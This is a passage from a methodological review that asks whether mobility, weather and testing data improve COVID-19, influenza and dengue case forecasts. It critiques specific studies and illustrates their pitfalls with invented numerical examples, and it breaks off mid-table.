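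The forecasts of total cases over the next 14 days followed a similar course. The version with commuting data had the lower MAE on most dates, but the two errors were practically equal after stricter measures on 4 November. Over the whole half-year, commuting data lowered the average error in 319 of the 355 municipalities. This count doesn't measure the size of the gain, and the paper plots the errors without listing their values. The gain tended to be larger in municipalities with more incoming commuters relative to their population, with a correlation of 0.56.

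Hssayeni and colleagues forecast new cases over the next two weeks in 531 of the more densely populated US counties. They used an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that processes a series step by step and uses information from earlier steps, and ran it with and without Apple's driving data. They chose the network's design using data up to July 2020 and retrained the network every week during the test period.

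| Data | MAE with mobility | MAE without | Correlation with mobility | Correlation without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training counties, up to July 2020 | 169.6 | 182.1 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Other counties, up to July 2020 | 146.0 | 150.9 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| All counties, August 2020 to January 2021 | 605.4 | 596.7 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Up to July, driving data improved the predictions even in counties that the network had not trained on. From August, adding the driving data barely changed the correlation with the true counts and raised the error by 1.5%. The network's learning about mobility carried over to new places but not to new dates, which a test on left-out regions, such as the Swiss one, cannot detect.

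### Ten datasets compared over eight months

Abrar and colleagues studied when mobility data improve case forecasts, using ten datasets from four companies that covered March to November 2020. Apple supplied requests for driving directions, Google supplied workplace visits, and the analytics company Descartes supplied the typical distance people travelled. SafeGraph supplied the other seven datasets: trips into, within and out of each county, and visits to grocery stores, religious organisations, restaurants and schools.

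The researchers fitted two linear regressions for each county at each forecast horizon (1, 7, 14, 21 and 28 days). One predicted cases from one past case value, and the other added one mobility value, lagged by ten days. They trained each model on 60 days of data and used it to forecast the following period. They then moved this window forward one day at a time, which gave 170 pairs of training and test periods.

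As their score they took *Spearman's rank correlation* between predicted and actual cases across counties, which measures how well a forecast puts the counties in the right order. The gain from mobility on day $d$ is

$$ci_d = \rho_d^{\text{mobility}} - \rho_d^{\text{baseline}}$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation. A positive value means that the model with mobility ordered the counties better. For Apple's data, the gain at horizons of a week or more changed as follows:

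| Forecast dates in 2020 | Gain from Apple driving data |
| --- | --- |
| From 17 May to about 8 June | Negative |
| The next two months | Up to 0.3, larger at longer horizons |
| August to October | Around zero or negative |
| From 1 October | Positive but below 0.1 |

Mobility data made almost no difference to forecasts one day ahead. The other datasets showed much the same pattern. At their best, Google's data also added about 0.3, the Descartes data and SafeGraph's trip counts about 0.2, and SafeGraph's data on visits to places about 0.1. Data on visits to schools were an exception, with large gains after October. These figures are weak evidence for ranking the companies, because each dataset covered a different set of counties.

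Rank correlation ignores the size of forecast errors, which is a serious drawback in a measure of accuracy. Suppose four counties report 10, 20, 40 and 80 cases. A forecast of 100, 200, 400 and 800 has a perfect rank correlation of 1, although its mean absolute error is 337.5. A forecast of 21, 19, 41 and 79 has a mean absolute error of only 3.5, but its rank correlation is 0.8 because it swaps the order of the two smallest counties. If people stay at home nationwide and cases fall everywhere, a model that predicts the fall may be far more accurate than one that doesn't, yet have no higher rank correlation. Abrar and colleagues therefore could not detect one of the main benefits that mobility data might bring.

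Their baseline is also simple. It uses only one past case value, which doesn't show whether a county's cases are rising or falling. Unless the fitted weights have changed in between, it gives the same forecast at 100 cases a day whether cases are rising or falling. A mobility series rising at the same time as cases could supply the missing trend, but two or three past case values might have done so just as well. McDonald and colleagues' AR model uses three. Some of the gain in June and July 2020 may therefore come from the poor baseline. A gain of 0.3 is possible only if the baseline's rank correlation was 0.7 or lower, which is surprisingly low for counties of such different sizes.

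It is also unclear from the paper whether the ten-day mobility lag is counted back from the forecast date or from the date being predicted. If it is counted from the predicted date, a 28-day forecast uses mobility data from 18 days after the forecast was made. If it is counted from the forecast date, the same forecast uses mobility data from 38 days before the cases it is meant to predict, a gap much longer than the usual delay between infection and reporting.

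These weaknesses mostly make the summer gains less certain. They cast less doubt on the later result, because mobility data did not improve forecasts from August to October even against a baseline that was easy to beat. A model with several mobility lags, scored by its error, might still have shown a gain. Abrar and colleagues add that the companies no longer offer these datasets for free, so even a real gain would have to justify the cost of the data.

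### Later studies that favour mobility

Perofsky, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of human mobility on the citywide transmission dynamics*, studied 18 respiratory viruses in Seattle between November 2018 and June 2022. For three of them, including SARS-CoV-2, they forecast the daily reproduction number one week ahead. Their baseline model already used values from the previous 14 days. Adding mobility data lowered the RMSE for SARS-CoV-2 by 13% in 2021 and 2022. Data on vaccination and variants did not improve the forecasts.

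Over the whole study period, however, mobility did not improve on the baseline for any of the three viruses. The 13% gain was also a reduction in an already small error. Across the full period, the model with mobility had an RMSE of about 0.03 in the reproduction number for the COVID-19 virus. If the error was similar in 2021 and 2022, the gain was less than 0.005, which would change case numbers by about half a percent per generation of infections.

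Perofsky and colleagues' models predicted the reproduction number, which the researchers reconstructed afterwards by tracing cases back to their likely dates of infection. This was easier than forecasting cases in real time, because the baseline and the mobility model both used recent values that a forecaster would not yet have known. Many of the people infected in the previous week would not have taken a test yet. The result is good evidence that mobility was related to transmission in those years, but weaker evidence that mobility data would have improved a published case forecast.

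Nazir, Shorfuzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting COVID-19 new cases using NBEATS deep learning and mobility data*, conclude that mobility provides "substantial value", which is more favourable than their numbers support. They forecast daily cases in the United States, the United Kingdom, Brazil and Russia, with and without Google and Apple mobility data. Their model was N-BEATS, a neural network made of many small blocks, each of which predicts what the blocks before it missed.

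Their tables contain 208 such pairs of runs. These cover four countries, two study periods, two ways of dividing the data and 13 settings of the time step. The RMSE was lower with mobility in only 74 of them, or 36%. The result depends strongly on how the researchers divided the data:

| Division of the data | Pairs of runs | Lower RMSE with mobility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 70% for training, last 30% for testing | 104 | 57 |
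| Two halves, each split evenly into training and testing | 104 | 17 |

The evidence for mobility data is strongest in the United States, where forecasts with the 70:30 split were better with mobility data in 20 of 26 pairs. The network could be very unstable, however. In one of these pairs, its RMSE was about 5.7 million cases a day without mobility data and 82,000 with it. Most other settings gave errors of around 100,000 without mobility data, so this one failure would dominate an average over all settings.

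Nazir and colleagues compared their network with the same network without mobility data, which is the right baseline for measuring what mobility adds. But they included no simple autoregressive (AR) model to show whether either version forecast well. They left out ARIMA, a standard family of such models, arguing that it is linear and cannot follow abrupt changes. They also ran no significance tests. Their case data are complete series from Our World in Data, up to March 2022 for the longer period, not vintage data (the figures available when each forecast would have been made). They acknowledge later corrections and delayed updates as a source of uncertainty.

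### Forecasts with unknown future mobility

Future mobility is unknown when a forecast is made, so in the French forecasts described earlier, Mao and colleagues assumed that mobility-based contacts would stay at their last observed level. Their forecasts of hospital admissions had a mean WIS of 2,443. Three standard statistical methods that used only past admissions did worse, with scores between 3,047 and 4,148.

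The mobility version was about 20% better than the best of the three. But it also had a detailed epidemic model with age groups and stages of illness, so the difference cannot be credited to mobility alone. The same epidemic model forecast more accurately when it took its contacts from a language model instead of mobility data. Mao and colleagues did not run forecasts with contacts fixed at their pre-pandemic pattern, which they would have needed to isolate what mobility adds.

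They did use that fixed pre-pandemic pattern when they reconstructed past admissions. Every version of the model had a factor that scaled all contacts up or down over time until the model matched total admissions. With this factor, even the version with fixed contacts came within about 2% of the true total, so the model could set the overall level of transmission from admissions alone, without mobility data. But the fixed contacts produced 24% too many admissions among adults under 65 and 10% too few among older people. The mobility-based contacts performed well in both groups, so mobility data may be more useful for predicting who falls ill than how many do.

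### Why the link with cases weakened

According to Abrar and colleagues, two short early papers found that the strong correlation between mobility and cases at the start of the pandemic did not last. These were *Limitations of using mobile phone data to model COVID-19 transmission in the USA*, by Badr and Gardner, and *Associations between phone mobility data and COVID-19 cases*, by Gatalo and colleagues. Each used a single mobility dataset and examined only correlations, so neither tested whether mobility data improved forecasts.

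As people cut back on travel in spring 2020, they also kept their distance, cancelled gatherings and, in some places, began to wear masks. Ilin and colleagues suggest that their model may have worked well partly because mobility was a proxy for these other changes. A mobility weight estimated in those weeks also includes their effects. Once people travelled again but kept their masks on, a model with the same weight predicted too much transmission.

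The kind of contact that spread infection also changed. Schoot Uiterkamp and colleagues estimated that infections from local contacts rose steeply in the Netherlands between mid-August and the end of September 2020, while the infection rate linked to commuting stayed fairly stable. Schools had reopened, and commuting data do not include schoolchildren's contacts. The estimated share of local contacts rose again after the measures of 4 November, when many people worked from home. Commuting data also omit visits between friends in the same town.

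Growing immunity also weakens the link between mobility and cases. Perofsky and colleagues found that in autumn 2019, before COVID-19, visits to schools and other places tracked the spread of several seasonal viruses. For most of these viruses, the relationship was strongest at the start of the season, and the researchers attribute its later decline to growing immunity.

New variants can raise case counts even when mobility is low. Movement within and between Seattle's neighbourhoods was still below its pre-pandemic level in June 2022. By then the city had been through a wave of Omicron, which was more contagious and better at evading immunity.

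The relationship in Seattle did not simply fade with time. Perofsky and colleagues found that it came and went from wave to wave:

| Period | Correlation between mobility and the reproduction number |
| --- | --- |
| March 2020 | Negative, with mobility changing after transmission |
| Late April and May 2020 | 0.59 to 0.92 for most measures |
| Winter 2020–2021 | 0.57 to 0.85 for several measures |
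| Alpha wave, March to May 2021 | Not significant |
| Delta wave, June and July 2021 | 0.66 to 0.94 for several measures |
| Start of the Omicron wave, December 2021 | 0.63 to 0.89 for local movement and grocery visits |

The mobility measures associated with transmission also changed between waves. Visits to restaurants and religious services rose with transmission early in the winter wave, whereas small increases in grocery visits came before the Omicron wave. High correlations are easier to find when researchers can choose among many measures and time lags after a wave, but a forecaster has to choose the measure before the wave begins.

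The negative correlation in March 2020 suggests that people in Seattle stayed at home in response to reported cases or new restrictions. When people react to case numbers, mobility data partly repeat the case data, so adding them to a univariate model improves its forecasts only slightly.

Mobility is more informative when something other than the epidemic changes it. In February 2019, heavy snow closed schools and workplaces in Seattle for almost two weeks, and visits to schools fell by more than 75%. The reproduction numbers of the two types of respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of chest infections in infants, fell by 37% and 40%, but transmission of some other viruses did not fall.

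There were fewer such sudden changes from summer 2020, which also made the effect of mobility harder to estimate. If mobility hardly varies during the training period, the estimate is imprecise, and the error makes the forecasts worse. Frequent refitting does not solve this, because a short training period contains little variation in mobility, while a long one mixes months in which the same amount of movement led to different amounts of transmission. Abrar and colleagues refitted their models on the latest 60 days for every forecast date, and Hssayeni and colleagues retrained theirs every week, but the gains of the early months did not last in either study.

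## Does weather data improve case forecasts?

Weather data can improve forecasts of seasonal diseases. The best evidence, from influenza and dengue, suggests that most of the gain comes from knowing the time of year, which the date alone provides. Some COVID-19 studies also report gains, but the two with the clearest designs each tested their models on a single month, which is too short to separate the effect of the weather from everything else that changed at the same time.

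### How weather could affect transmission

Weather can change how long a virus survives in the air and how much time people spend together indoors. The evidence on survival is clearest for influenza. *The use of ambient humidity conditions to improve influenza forecast* (Shaman, Kandula and colleagues, 2017) cites laboratory experiments in which airborne influenza virus survived longer when relative humidity was below 40%, and guinea pigs infected one another more easily in dry air. Heated rooms in winter often have a relative humidity of 10–40%, and people in rich countries spend about 90% of their time indoors. Indoor humidity closely follows the amount of water vapour outdoors, so forecasters can use ordinary weather records.

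Shaman and colleagues' model turns this into an equation for the basic reproduction number, which is the reproduction number when nobody is immune:

$$R_0(t) = R_{0,\min} + (R_{0,\max} - R_{0,\min})\,e^{-180\,q(t)}$$

Here $q(t)$ is the *specific humidity*, in kilograms of water vapour per kilogram of air. $R_0$ is close to its maximum in dry air and close to its minimum in humid air. The number 180 comes from the laboratory data on virus survival.

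For the COVID-19 virus, even the direction of humidity's effect is uncertain. *Prediction of COVID‐19 cases using the weather integrated deep learning approach* (Bhimala, Patra and colleagues, 2021) cites both a physical model in which humid air helps the virus survive by keeping droplets from drying out, and an early study in which each extra percentage point of humidity was associated with 0.85% fewer new cases.

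### Why a few months are not enough

A new virus can spread in any season because almost nobody is immune, and this hides the effect of the weather. In the equation above, the actual reproduction number is $R_0$ times the share of people who are still susceptible, and cases grow if it is above 1. Suppose $R_0$ ranges from 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the weather (invented values). While almost everyone is susceptible, the actual number is above 1 across that whole range, so cases grow whatever the weather.

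| | Dry winter air (q = 0.002) | Humid summer air (q = 0.015) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $R_0$ | 2.11 | 1.29 |
| Familiar strain, 60% susceptible | 1.26 | 0.77 |
| New strain, 95% susceptible | 2.00 | 1.22 |

The familiar strain spreads in winter and dies down in summer, so a few years of case counts show the seasonal pattern. The new strain grows in both seasons. A forecaster who has seen only its first summer has no winter to compare it with, and by the time winter comes, immunity, restrictions and the virus itself may all have changed. Daily data do not solve this problem, because a year of daily counts still covers only one winter.

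### Weather in neural networks for COVID-19

Bhimala and colleagues forecast daily cases in Indian states with LSTMs. They trained the networks on data from April to June 2020 and tested them on the 31 days of July. One network used past cases alone. Four others each added one weather series, either specific humidity or the maximum, minimum or mean temperature. The latest data in each forecast were between 1 and 14 days old.

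The results varied by state. The network that used only case counts did well in six states, including Delhi and Karnataka. Adding humidity data improved the forecasts in six western and north-western states, and adding temperature data improved them in Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and Kerala. In Maharashtra, which had the most cases, the humidity network's average error was below 8% with week-old data, while the other networks forecast too many cases. In Andhra Pradesh and Karnataka, the networks with weather data forecast too few cases, while the cases-only network's error one day ahead was below 15%. The paper plots most of the forecast errors without listing their values, so the typical gain is unclear.

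Bhimala and colleagues compared four weather networks with one univariate network, so one of the weather networks will often come first by luck. They also examined which weather series correlated with cases from April to July, a period that includes the test month. Because all the states went through the same July and the same monsoon, their results are not independent tests.

In *Univariate and Multivariate Long Short Term Memory (LSTM) Model to Predict Covid-19*, Shen, Abu Bakar and Mohamad (2023) used a longer training period for 13 Malaysian states, from October 2020 to September 2021, but again tested on one month, October 2021. They predicted active cases (people currently infected), which are easier to predict than new cases because the number changes slowly. They compared one univariate network with nine that each added a measure of temperature, humidity or wind speed.

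A weather network came first in seven states and the univariate network in six. If all ten networks had been equally good, the univariate network would have come first in only one or two states, so its six wins are evidence against a general benefit from weather data.

The results for the seven states where the weather networks did better are also doubtful. These include the three states where the univariate network did worst, with average errors of 8% to 13%, compared with 1.6% in its best state. Neural networks can give different results each time they are trained, so one poor training run may explain why the weather networks did better in these three states. The paper also lists identical values for the univariate network's mean absolute error and root mean squared error in six states, including five of the seven. The two measures can be equal only if every error has the same size, which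 is very unlikely over a month of forecasts. The paper shows the weather networks' errors only in charts.

*LSTM-Powered COVID-19 prediction in central Thailand incorporating meteorological and particulate matter data* found that adding relative humidity or wind speed lowered the average error compared with using cases alone. The researchers repeated each experiment 100 times to account for unstable training, so the gain did not come from one lucky run. But they used a single split, with 85% of the data for training and 15% for testing, so the gain may be specific to that test period.

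The gain was much larger in a comparison of LSTMs for cities in India, the United States and Sweden. Adding temperature and relative humidity lowered the percentage error by 64% on average relative to three univariate LSTMs. However, the researchers chose periods with little or no lockdown, which a forecaster cannot do in advance. A gain this large may also mean that the univariate LSTMs were poor, which a comparison with a simple AR model would have helped to check.

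### Temperature as a clock

Over a single wave, temperature and case growth often each rise or fall steadily. A model can then use temperature as a proxy for how far the wave has advanced, even if the weather has no effect on the virus.

In this invented example, case growth slows in spring only because people meet less often. One rule predicts daily growth from temperature (10 − 0.4 × temperature), and another predicts it from the month, numbered from April (8 − 2 × month number).

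| Month | Temperature (°C) | Actual daily growth | Temperature rule | Month-counting rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | 10 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| May | 15 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| June | 20 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| July (test) | 25 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| October | 10 | 0% | 6% | −6% |

Both rules fit the training months perfectly and pass the test in July, but their errors in October show that neither captures what drives the epidemic. After two weeks, the temperature rule's forecast is more than twice the true number of cases, and the month-counting rule's is less than half. A univariate model that continued the latest growth rate would have been correct.

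The Indian study has the same weakness. Specific humidity rose with the monsoon in June and July, while cases were climbing quickly, and the dry months before the monsoon included the national lockdown. A network could therefore forecast well in July by using humidity as a marker of a later stage of the epidemic. In the Swiss study, Schwabe and colleagues used daily maximum temperature from February to April 2020, when winter turned to spring and a lockdown took effect, so their temperature weight may also reflect the timing of the epidemic or the lockdown rather than an effect of temperature.

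The comparison of cities in three countries is another hint of this problem. Cases tended to rise with temperature in the cold regions and fall with it in the warm ones. If weather affected cases mainly by driving people indoors, the opposite pattern would be more likely, because people shelter from cold in Sweden and from heat in India.

McDonald and colleagues replaced their indicators with random draws from the indicators' own history. Doing the same with weather data cannot rule out a clock effect, where temperature improves forecasts only because it tracks the date. Random draws have no trend, so a steadily rising temperature could beat them for that reason alone. A better check is to replace the weather with a day counter, or with weather from the same dates in another year. If the forecasts are just as good, the weather in the year being forecast added nothing. Neither Bhimala and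 colleagues nor Shen and colleagues tried either replacement.

### Humidity and influenza over ten seasons

Influenza returns every winter, so researchers can test a weather effect on many seasons. Shaman and colleagues forecast influenza in 95 US cities over ten seasons between 2003 and 2015, leaving out the two affected by the 2009 pandemic. They ran the same epidemic models in four versions:

- The first kept $R_0$ constant through each forecast and used no humidity data.
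- The second used the average humidity for each calendar day and city, calculated from the years 1979 to 2002.
- The third used the humidity actually observed, including on days after the forecast date.
- The fourth used observed humidity up to the forecast date and the calendar average afterwards.

Including humidity improved the forecasts slightly. Among forecasts made one to four weeks before the predicted peak, 3.8% more predicted the week of the peak to within one week, and 4.4% more predicted its height to within 25%. The researchers also ranked the four versions by error for each city and week, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). If humidity made no difference, each version's average rank would be about 2.5.

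| Version | Height of peak | Week of peak | Next 2 weeks | Next 4 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No humidity | 2.89 | 2.88 | 2.69 | 2.64 |
| Calendar average | 2.36 | 2.33 | 2.35 | 2.36 |
| Observed humidity | 2.43 | 2.45 | 2.54 | 2.56 |
| Observed, then calendar average | 2.32 | 2.34 | 2.42 | 2.43 |

The calendar average did better than observed humidity on all four measures, even though it contains no information about the current year's weather. Observed humidity also had an unfair advantage, because it included values from after the forecast date. The version without humidity had no seasonal term, so the calendar average improved on it by adding information about the time of year.

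One possible explanation is that the models were too simple to use daily weather properly. Shaman and colleagues tested this by simulating epidemics in 61 cities, with observed daily humidity driving transmission. Even then, forecasts using calendar-average humidity most consistently came first or tied for first. Humidity swings from passing storms last only one to four days and may disrupt model fitting more than they help it.

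The results for the 95 cities are not independent, because the case data were based on Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza activity from web searches using the same algorithm everywhere. Shaman and colleagues warn that this may overstate the statistical significance of their results. However, the main finding also held in *Development and validation of influenza forecasting for 64 temperate and tropical countries*, where humidity improved forecasts for temperate countries before the peak of the season but made no difference after it. This may be because growing immunity brings cases down after the peak whatever the weather.

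### Climate and dengue

Weather data should be especially useful for forecasting dengue because mosquitoes spread the disease. Temperature, humidity and rain affect how mosquitoes breed and how long they live, and temperature also affects how well they transmit the virus.

In *Evaluating the performance of infectious disease forecasts*, Johansson, Reich and colleagues (2016) tested whether weather data improve forecasts of monthly dengue cases in Mexico, using case counts from 1985 to 2012. They forecast one to six months ahead and refitted their models every month. They compared 39 models on the years 1990 to 2007 and kept 2008 to 2012 for a final test.

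Nationally, adding temperature to an AR model based on last month's cases made its forecasts more accurate. But adding cases from the same season in earlier years helped much more, and once the model had those, weather brought almost no further gain at horizons of one to four months. Temperature was useful mainly as a proxy for the season, and the best model included it only at the three-month horizon.

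The researchers also picked the best short-term model for each of 17 Mexican states, and nine of these models included weather. In the final test, which covered the last five years, a single seasonal model without weather was about as accurate as these local models at one to two months, and more than 4% more accurate at three to six months. Only Jalisco had a clear gain from weather in both periods. In Michoacán, the model with temperature had looked best in the earlier years but did poorly in the final test.

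A forecasting contest provides weaker evidence in the same direction. *An open challenge to advance probabilistic forecasting for dengue epidemics* (Johansson, Apfeldorf and colleagues, 2019) compared 16 teams' forecasts for Iquitos, Peru, and San Juan, Puerto Rico, over eight seasons. The teams predicted the week of the peak, its height and the season's total. Each team's score was the average logarithm of the probability it had assigned to the actual outcome, so higher scores were better.

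Ten teams used climate data. After adjustment for factors such as the city, the season and the forecast week, models with climate data scored 0.14 lower than those without (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.19 lower). This means they gave the actual outcome about 13% less probability. The climate data may not have caused the lower scores, because the teams' models differed in many other ways. But a simple seasonal model without climate data outscored every team at forecasting the week of the peak.

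A short test period limits what a study can show about weather data, even when the study has years of records. *Comparison of ARIMA and LSTM in Forecasting the Incidence of HFMD* used four years of hand, foot and mouth disease data from Ningbo, China, and an LSTM with weather data was the most accurate of the four models it compared. But its plotted forecasts cover only December 2017, so they can't show whether weather data would help in other seasons.

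### When the weather itself adds information

The weather on a given day is the sum of two parts:

$$w_t = s_t + a_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the usual value for that date and $a_t$ is the *anomaly*, the amount by which this year's value differs from it. A model that includes the time of year as an input can estimate the effect of $s_t$ from past seasons, so only the anomaly can add new information.

The same humidity anomaly affects $R_0$ more in winter than in summer. With the invented values used earlier, a fall in specific humidity from 0.004 to 0.002 in winter raises $R_0$ by 15%, while the same fall in summer, from 0.015 to 0.013, raises it by only 3%. The winter effect is large enough to matter if the dry spell lasts, but a humid day mostly cancels the effect of a dry day before it.

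Some evidence suggests that lasting weather anomalies matter. Shaman, Pitzer and colleagues (2010), in *Absolute Humidity and the Seasonal Onset of Influenza in the Continental US*, found that the winter rise in influenza deaths tended to begin after weeks of unusually low humidity, which could not be predicted from the calendar date alone. But this is an association in past data, and using observed humidity did not improve the later forecasts for 95 cities.

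Extreme weather can also change behaviour suddenly, as the 2019 snowstorm in Seattle did. The storm slowed the spread of some viruses, but Perofsky and colleagues found that the reproduction number of human metapneumovirus, a common respiratory virus, rose by 19%. To use the storm in a forecast, a forecaster would have needed to know which viruses it would slow.

For COVID-19, a fair test would take a model that includes recent cases and the time of year, and compare its forecasts over several winters with and without the weather anomalies known on the forecast date.

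## Does testing data improve case forecasts?

Testing data can help show whether cases are rising because more people are infected or because more people are taking tests. They have improved estimates of the epidemic's past course and, in one study, forecasts of deaths. There seems to be no published comparison, even from 2025 or 2026, of case forecasts from the same model with and without testing data.

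Unlike mobility and weather, testing mainly changes how many infections enter the count (the detected share $\rho_t$ in the reporting equation), not how fast the virus spreads. Forecasters use two measures of testing. *Test volume*, $T_t$, is the number of tests done in a period, and *test positivity*, $P_t$, is the share of those tests that are positive. If each case is one positive test, the case count is their product:

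$$C_t = T_t \times P_t$$

### When more tests mean more cases

How strongly test volume affects the case count depends on who gets the tests. Besserve, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2020), in *Assaying Large-scale Testing Models to Interpret COVID-19 Case Numbers*, describe three situations:

- **Enough tests.** Everyone who meets the official criteria gets a test. Cases are then proportional to the number of infectious people, and test volume adds no information.
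- **Scarce tests.** The authorities use every test they have, starting with the people most likely to be infected. Cases are then roughly proportional to infectious people times tests, so positivity tracks the epidemic better than the case count does.
- **Plentiful tests.** Extra tests go to people who are less likely to be infected. Cases rise by a smaller percentage than tests, and positivity falls even if infections stay level.

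In this invented example, infections stay level while weekly tests double from 10,000 to 20,000. Three models each estimate how infections have changed and assume the same change next week, with tests staying at 20,000. The AR model treats any growth in cases as growth in infections. The volume model is fitted to earlier testing expansions, in which doubling tests raised cases by half, so it attributes only the rest of the change in cases to infections. The positivity model assumes that infections are proportional to positivity, the share of tests that are positive.

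| | Extra tests go to people at lower risk | Extra tests go to people at equal risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported cases | 1,000 → 1,500 | 1,000 → 2,000 |
| Positivity | 10% → 7.5% | 10% → 10% |
| AR model | Infections +50%, forecast 2,250 | Infections +100%, forecast 4,000 |
| Volume model | No change, forecast 1,500 | Infections +33%, forecast 2,667 |
| Positivity model | Infections −25%, forecast 1,125 | No change, forecast 2,000 |
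| Actual | No change, 1,500 cases | No change, 2,000 cases |

The AR model is wrong in both columns. The volume model is right only if the new tests find cases at the same rate as earlier expansions in testing did. The positivity model is right only if the newly tested people are as likely to be infected as the other people tested.

Tests and cases in the right-hand column could also have doubled because infections doubled and twice as many people felt ill and asked for a test. In that case, the AR model would be right and the positivity model wrong. A forecaster therefore needs to know why test volume rose, for example whether new test sites opened that week.

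### Better estimates of past infections

Besserve and colleagues tested which of these situations best matched the data from 2020. For each one, they estimated infections from cases and tests, used the estimates to predict deaths over time, and compared the predictions with recorded deaths in 66 countries and 40 US states. Positivity predicted deaths better than raw case counts did, and a version that allowed for each extra test finding fewer infections did better still.

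In the international data, cases were roughly proportional to test volume between about 38 and 1,700 daily tests per million people. Above that range, positivity increasingly understated the epidemic. In 13 countries before their first lockdowns, correcting case counts for testing lowered the median estimated growth rate from 0.20 per day, a doubling every three and a half days, to 0.07, a doubling about every ten days.

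*Incorporating testing volume into estimation of effective reproduction number dynamics* (Goldstein, Wakefield and Minin, 2022) also found that accounting for the number of tests improved estimates of the reproduction number, in simulations and in California data. These results are evidence that test data help to interpret past cases, but not that they improve forecasts, because a forecaster also has to predict how many tests people will take.

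*Semi-parametric modeling of SARS-CoV-2 transmission using tests, cases, deaths, and seroprevalence data* (2020), which models Orange County, California, does not forecast cases because they depend on future test numbers. It forecasts test positivity instead, which requires only a rough guess at those numbers. Its positivity forecasts were good one week ahead but poor at four weeks when conditions were changing quickly. Cases can still be forecast by assuming that test volume will stay the same, but any error in that assumption carries over to the forecast.

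### The stacked recurrent networks

In *Examining Deep Learning Models with Multiple Data Sources for COVID-19 Forecasting*, Wang, Adiga and colleagues (2020) forecast weekly cases one to four weeks ahead in eight countries, 50 US states and 2,952 US counties. They trained several recurrent neural networks, including LSTMs, and then a small network to combine their forecasts, a method called *stacking*. The data ran from March to August 2020, and they retrained the recurrent networks for each week's forecast from late May onward.

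Some of the networks used only past cases. Others also used deaths and the growth rates of cases and deaths. Only the state-level networks had testing data, in the form of tests per 100,000 people and positivity. None used mobility data. This table gives the RMSE in weekly cases, averaged over the networks of each type:

| Forecast | States, 1 week | States, 4 weeks | Counties, 1 week | Counties, 4 weeks |
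| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Networks with cases only | 1,824 | 4,610 | 56 | 112 |
| Networks with several inputs | 1,607 | 4,110 | 50 | 99 |
| Latest value repeated | 1,095 | 2,466 | 37 | 71 |
| Stacked networks | 1,261 | 2,107 | 46 | 62 |

Across the four horizons, the extra inputs lowered the RMSE by 11% to 15% in the states and by 11% to 12% in the counties. The county inputs included no testing data, so most of the gain in the states may have come from deaths and growth rates. Wang and colleagues call testing a critical factor and point to its absence from the country-level data, where the extra inputs did not help consistently. But testing was also absent from the county data, where the extra inputs did help.

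The networks also differed in more than their inputs. Half of those with several inputs had an added layer that weighted the inputs. To forecast more than one week ahead, the cases-only networks used their own forecast for one week as input for the next, while the networks with several inputs had a separate model for each horizon. The result also depends on the error measure. In the states, the average percentage error one week ahead rose from 891% to 1,450% with the extra inputs. Errors this large probably come from weeks with very few cases.

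Both types of network had a higher RMSE than a forecast that repeated the latest value. In the states, the stacked networks beat that forecast by 15% to 20% when predicting two or more weeks ahead, but they combined networks with and without testing data. Their advantage may also be overstated, because for each week it predicted, the stacking network trained on the same region's other weeks, apparently including later ones.

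### Ablations that include testing data

In *DeepCOVID*, Rodríguez, Tabassum and colleagues (2021) report the closest thing to an ablation of testing data. They submitted weekly forecasts from their neural network to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. For forecasts made between June and September 2020, they removed one group of inputs at a time and retrained the network on the data available each week. The testing group contained the number of people tested, the number of negative results, and two measures of how many health facilities were reporting.

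Removing this group made the forecasts worse for the United States and for all three states in the comparison. The researchers report the difference as a t-statistic, which is the change in error divided by its uncertainty. Values above about 2 usually count as significant.

| Inputs removed | United States | California | Georgia | Texas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | 6.10 | 8.77 | 2.66 | 2.63 |
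| Mobility | 10.02 | 9.40 | 3.28 | 2.85 |

The t-statistics do not show how large the gain was, and they may overstate its certainty because the researchers made many predictions for each week from resampled data, which are not independent. The network predicted deaths and hospital admissions, not cases. Testing data are easier to use for this purpose, because a model for deaths needs them only to interpret recent cases. In a case forecast, future testing also affects the number of reported cases that the model has to predict.

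Other models with testing inputs provide even less evidence about what those inputs contributed. *Interpretable Sequence Learning for COVID-19 Forecasting* (Arık, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a Google model that separates detected from undetected infections. Test volume and positivity help set the rate at which undetected infections become detected, which is the rate testing should affect in theory. When the researchers removed the part of the model that used covariates, the average error of 14-day death forecasts rose from 32.9 to 69.2 on one forecast date, but only from 26.5 to 28.7 on another two weeks later. They removed mobility, government restrictions and population data along with the testing data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of testing. They also used data that included later corrections.

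*Neural Relational Autoregression for High-Resolution COVID-19 Forecasting* (Le, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2021) presents a Facebook model that forecasts cases by county. The model used the total number of laboratory tests in each state and kept that number constant after the forecast date. It had the best average rank among the county models on the US hub from July 2020 to April 2021. The ablations removed parts of the model's structure but never the testing data, so that data may not have contributed to its high rank.

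*COVID-19: Short-term forecast of ICU beds in times of crisis* directly compared ARIMA forecasts of the number of intensive care patients made with and without data on new cases and test positivity. The forecasts were so similar that the researchers kept only one version.

### Positivity partly repeats the case count

Positivity is cases divided by tests, so a model that already uses past cases has half of this information. Taking logarithms makes the overlap exact. If a model gives past cases the weight $\beta$ and positivity the weight $\gamma$, then

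$$\beta \log C_t + \gamma \log P_t = (\beta + \gamma)\log C_t - \gamma \log T_t$$

A linear model with cases and positivity can therefore make the same forecasts as one with cases and test volume. The only new information is the number of tests. If that number is constant at 20,000, a positivity of 5% always means 1,000 cases, and positivity adds nothing. A neural network may still learn more easily from positivity than from test volume, but it receives no additional data.

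This is why a strong correlation between positivity and later hospital numbers is weak evidence for using positivity as a covariate. *Predictive Capacity of COVID-19 Test Positivity Rate* (Fenga and Gaspari, 2021) reports such a correlation for a redefined positivity rate.

### Sudden changes in testing

Test volume can change suddenly when a government opens test sites or restricts who may use them. In the example above, suppose infections stay level but the authorities limit tests to people with symptoms. Weekly tests fall from 20,000 to 10,000, but cases fall only from 1,500 to 1,350, because the remaining tests go to people who are more likely to be infected.

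| Model | Estimated change in infections | Forecast for next week |
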